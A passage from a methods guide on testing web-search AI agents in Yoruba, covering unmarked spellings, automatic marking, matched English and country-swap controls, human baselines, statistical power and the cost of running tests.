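A second speaker then checks that the source supports the answer and looks for other answers that fit. If another answer fits, the writer adds a condition to the question. Aji and colleagues use details that identify the right answer without making it easier to find, such as the exact number of cat illustrations in a book.

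People often type Yoruba without its tone marks and dots, so *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ̀* (vehicle) and *oko* (farm) can all appear as "oko". Testers should accept unmarked spellings in answers unless the question is about the marks. They should also log whether the agent's queries have marks, because a search engine may return different pages for marked and unmarked spellings.

Automatic marking works well for short answers, at least in the languages of HyperBrowseComp. Aji and colleagues had three other models re-mark 3,384 responses, and each agreed with the original verdict at least 98.7% of the time. African languages may be harder to mark. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's ratings of tutoring answers with native speakers' ratings and found larger disagreements in Yoruba and Zulu than in several other languages. This may not apply to short answers, since tutoring answers are much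 longer than a name or a number. In any case, with 200 questions, a Yoruba speaker can check every verdict.

### A matched English set

The simplest control is to have a bilingual speaker translate every question into English and run the same agent on both versions. The page stays the same, so the comparison shows how much the language of the question matters. A second bilingual speaker should check the translations.

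This control doesn't show how much the Nigerian web itself holds the agent back. For that, the tester can copy Afolabi and colleagues and change the country. A question about the number of pupils in an Oyo State school district becomes one about a county in England. Running both in both languages gives four scores:

| | Question in English | Question in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about England | $A_{11}$ | $A_{12}$ |
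| Fact about Nigeria | $A_{21}$ | $A_{22}$ |

The difference $A_{11} - A_{12}$ measures how much performance drops when the agent is asked in Yoruba about facts that are well documented in English. The difference $A_{11} - A_{21}$ measures how much it drops when the agent is asked in English about Nigeria. If $A_{21} - A_{22}$ is much larger than $A_{11} - A_{12}$, asking in Yoruba lowers performance more on Nigerian subjects, perhaps because the agent fails to switch to English sources.

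Some local questions have no English counterpart, and it's better to leave them out of this comparison than to invent one. Each question also needs a label for how local it is. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) notes that natively written tests vary widely in how local they are, so knowing that a test is "native" doesn't show whether it covers local facts.

### Human baselines

A human baseline helps show whether an agent fails because it is weak or because the answer is nearly impossible to find. For example, Aji and colleagues gave a small sample of questions to native speakers, who solved six of the ten Indonesian questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved three.

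Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, because a score of six out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A tester with a modest budget could give each of 50 questions to two people who didn't write any of them. These people should be allowed to use any search engine, and should record which language they searched in and where they found the answer. If they regularly find answers in English that the agent looks for only in Yoruba, the developer could start by making the agent search in English too.

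The analysis should account for differences in people's search skill and in the difficulty of each question. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), which compares models with people on reading, uses a mixed-effects model for this purpose.

### How many questions are enough

The table shows the smallest accuracy difference between two languages, in percentage points, that a test would detect 80% of the time. It assumes accuracy near 45%, one run per question, and results that differ between the two languages on 24% of paired questions, as in the earlier 300-question example.

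| Questions per language | Same questions in both languages | Separately written English questions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 22 | 33 |
| 50 | 19 | 28 |
| 100 | 14 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 14 |
| 300 | 8 | 11 |

HyperBrowseComp has about 35 questions in each language. That many could reveal a collapse like Llama's in Amharic, but not a loss of 10 points. Comparing the language gap between two needs takes even more questions. With 100 paired questions for each need, the two gaps would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be detectable.

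Questions from the same source add less information than their number suggests. In NaijaFacts, 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from one survey report, so an agent that found that report could answer most of the test. If $m$ questions share each source and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a test has 100 questions, five from each source, and results on questions from the same source have a correlation of 0.3, the test gives about as much information as 45 independent questions. Limiting each source to one or two questions avoids most of this loss of information.

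Running the agent can also be expensive. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses only 120 BrowseComp questions because the full set costs too much for many academic labs. In HyperBrowseComp, runs with an external search tool used 1.3 to 2.2 million tokens per question. At that rate, running 300 questions three times in each of two languages would take about 2.4 to 4 billion tokens. A sensible compromise is to run 100 paired questions once, have a native speaker read the failures, and write more questions only for the need where the agent seems weakest. The estimate of the gap should come from the new questions, since the first 100 were used to choose that need.
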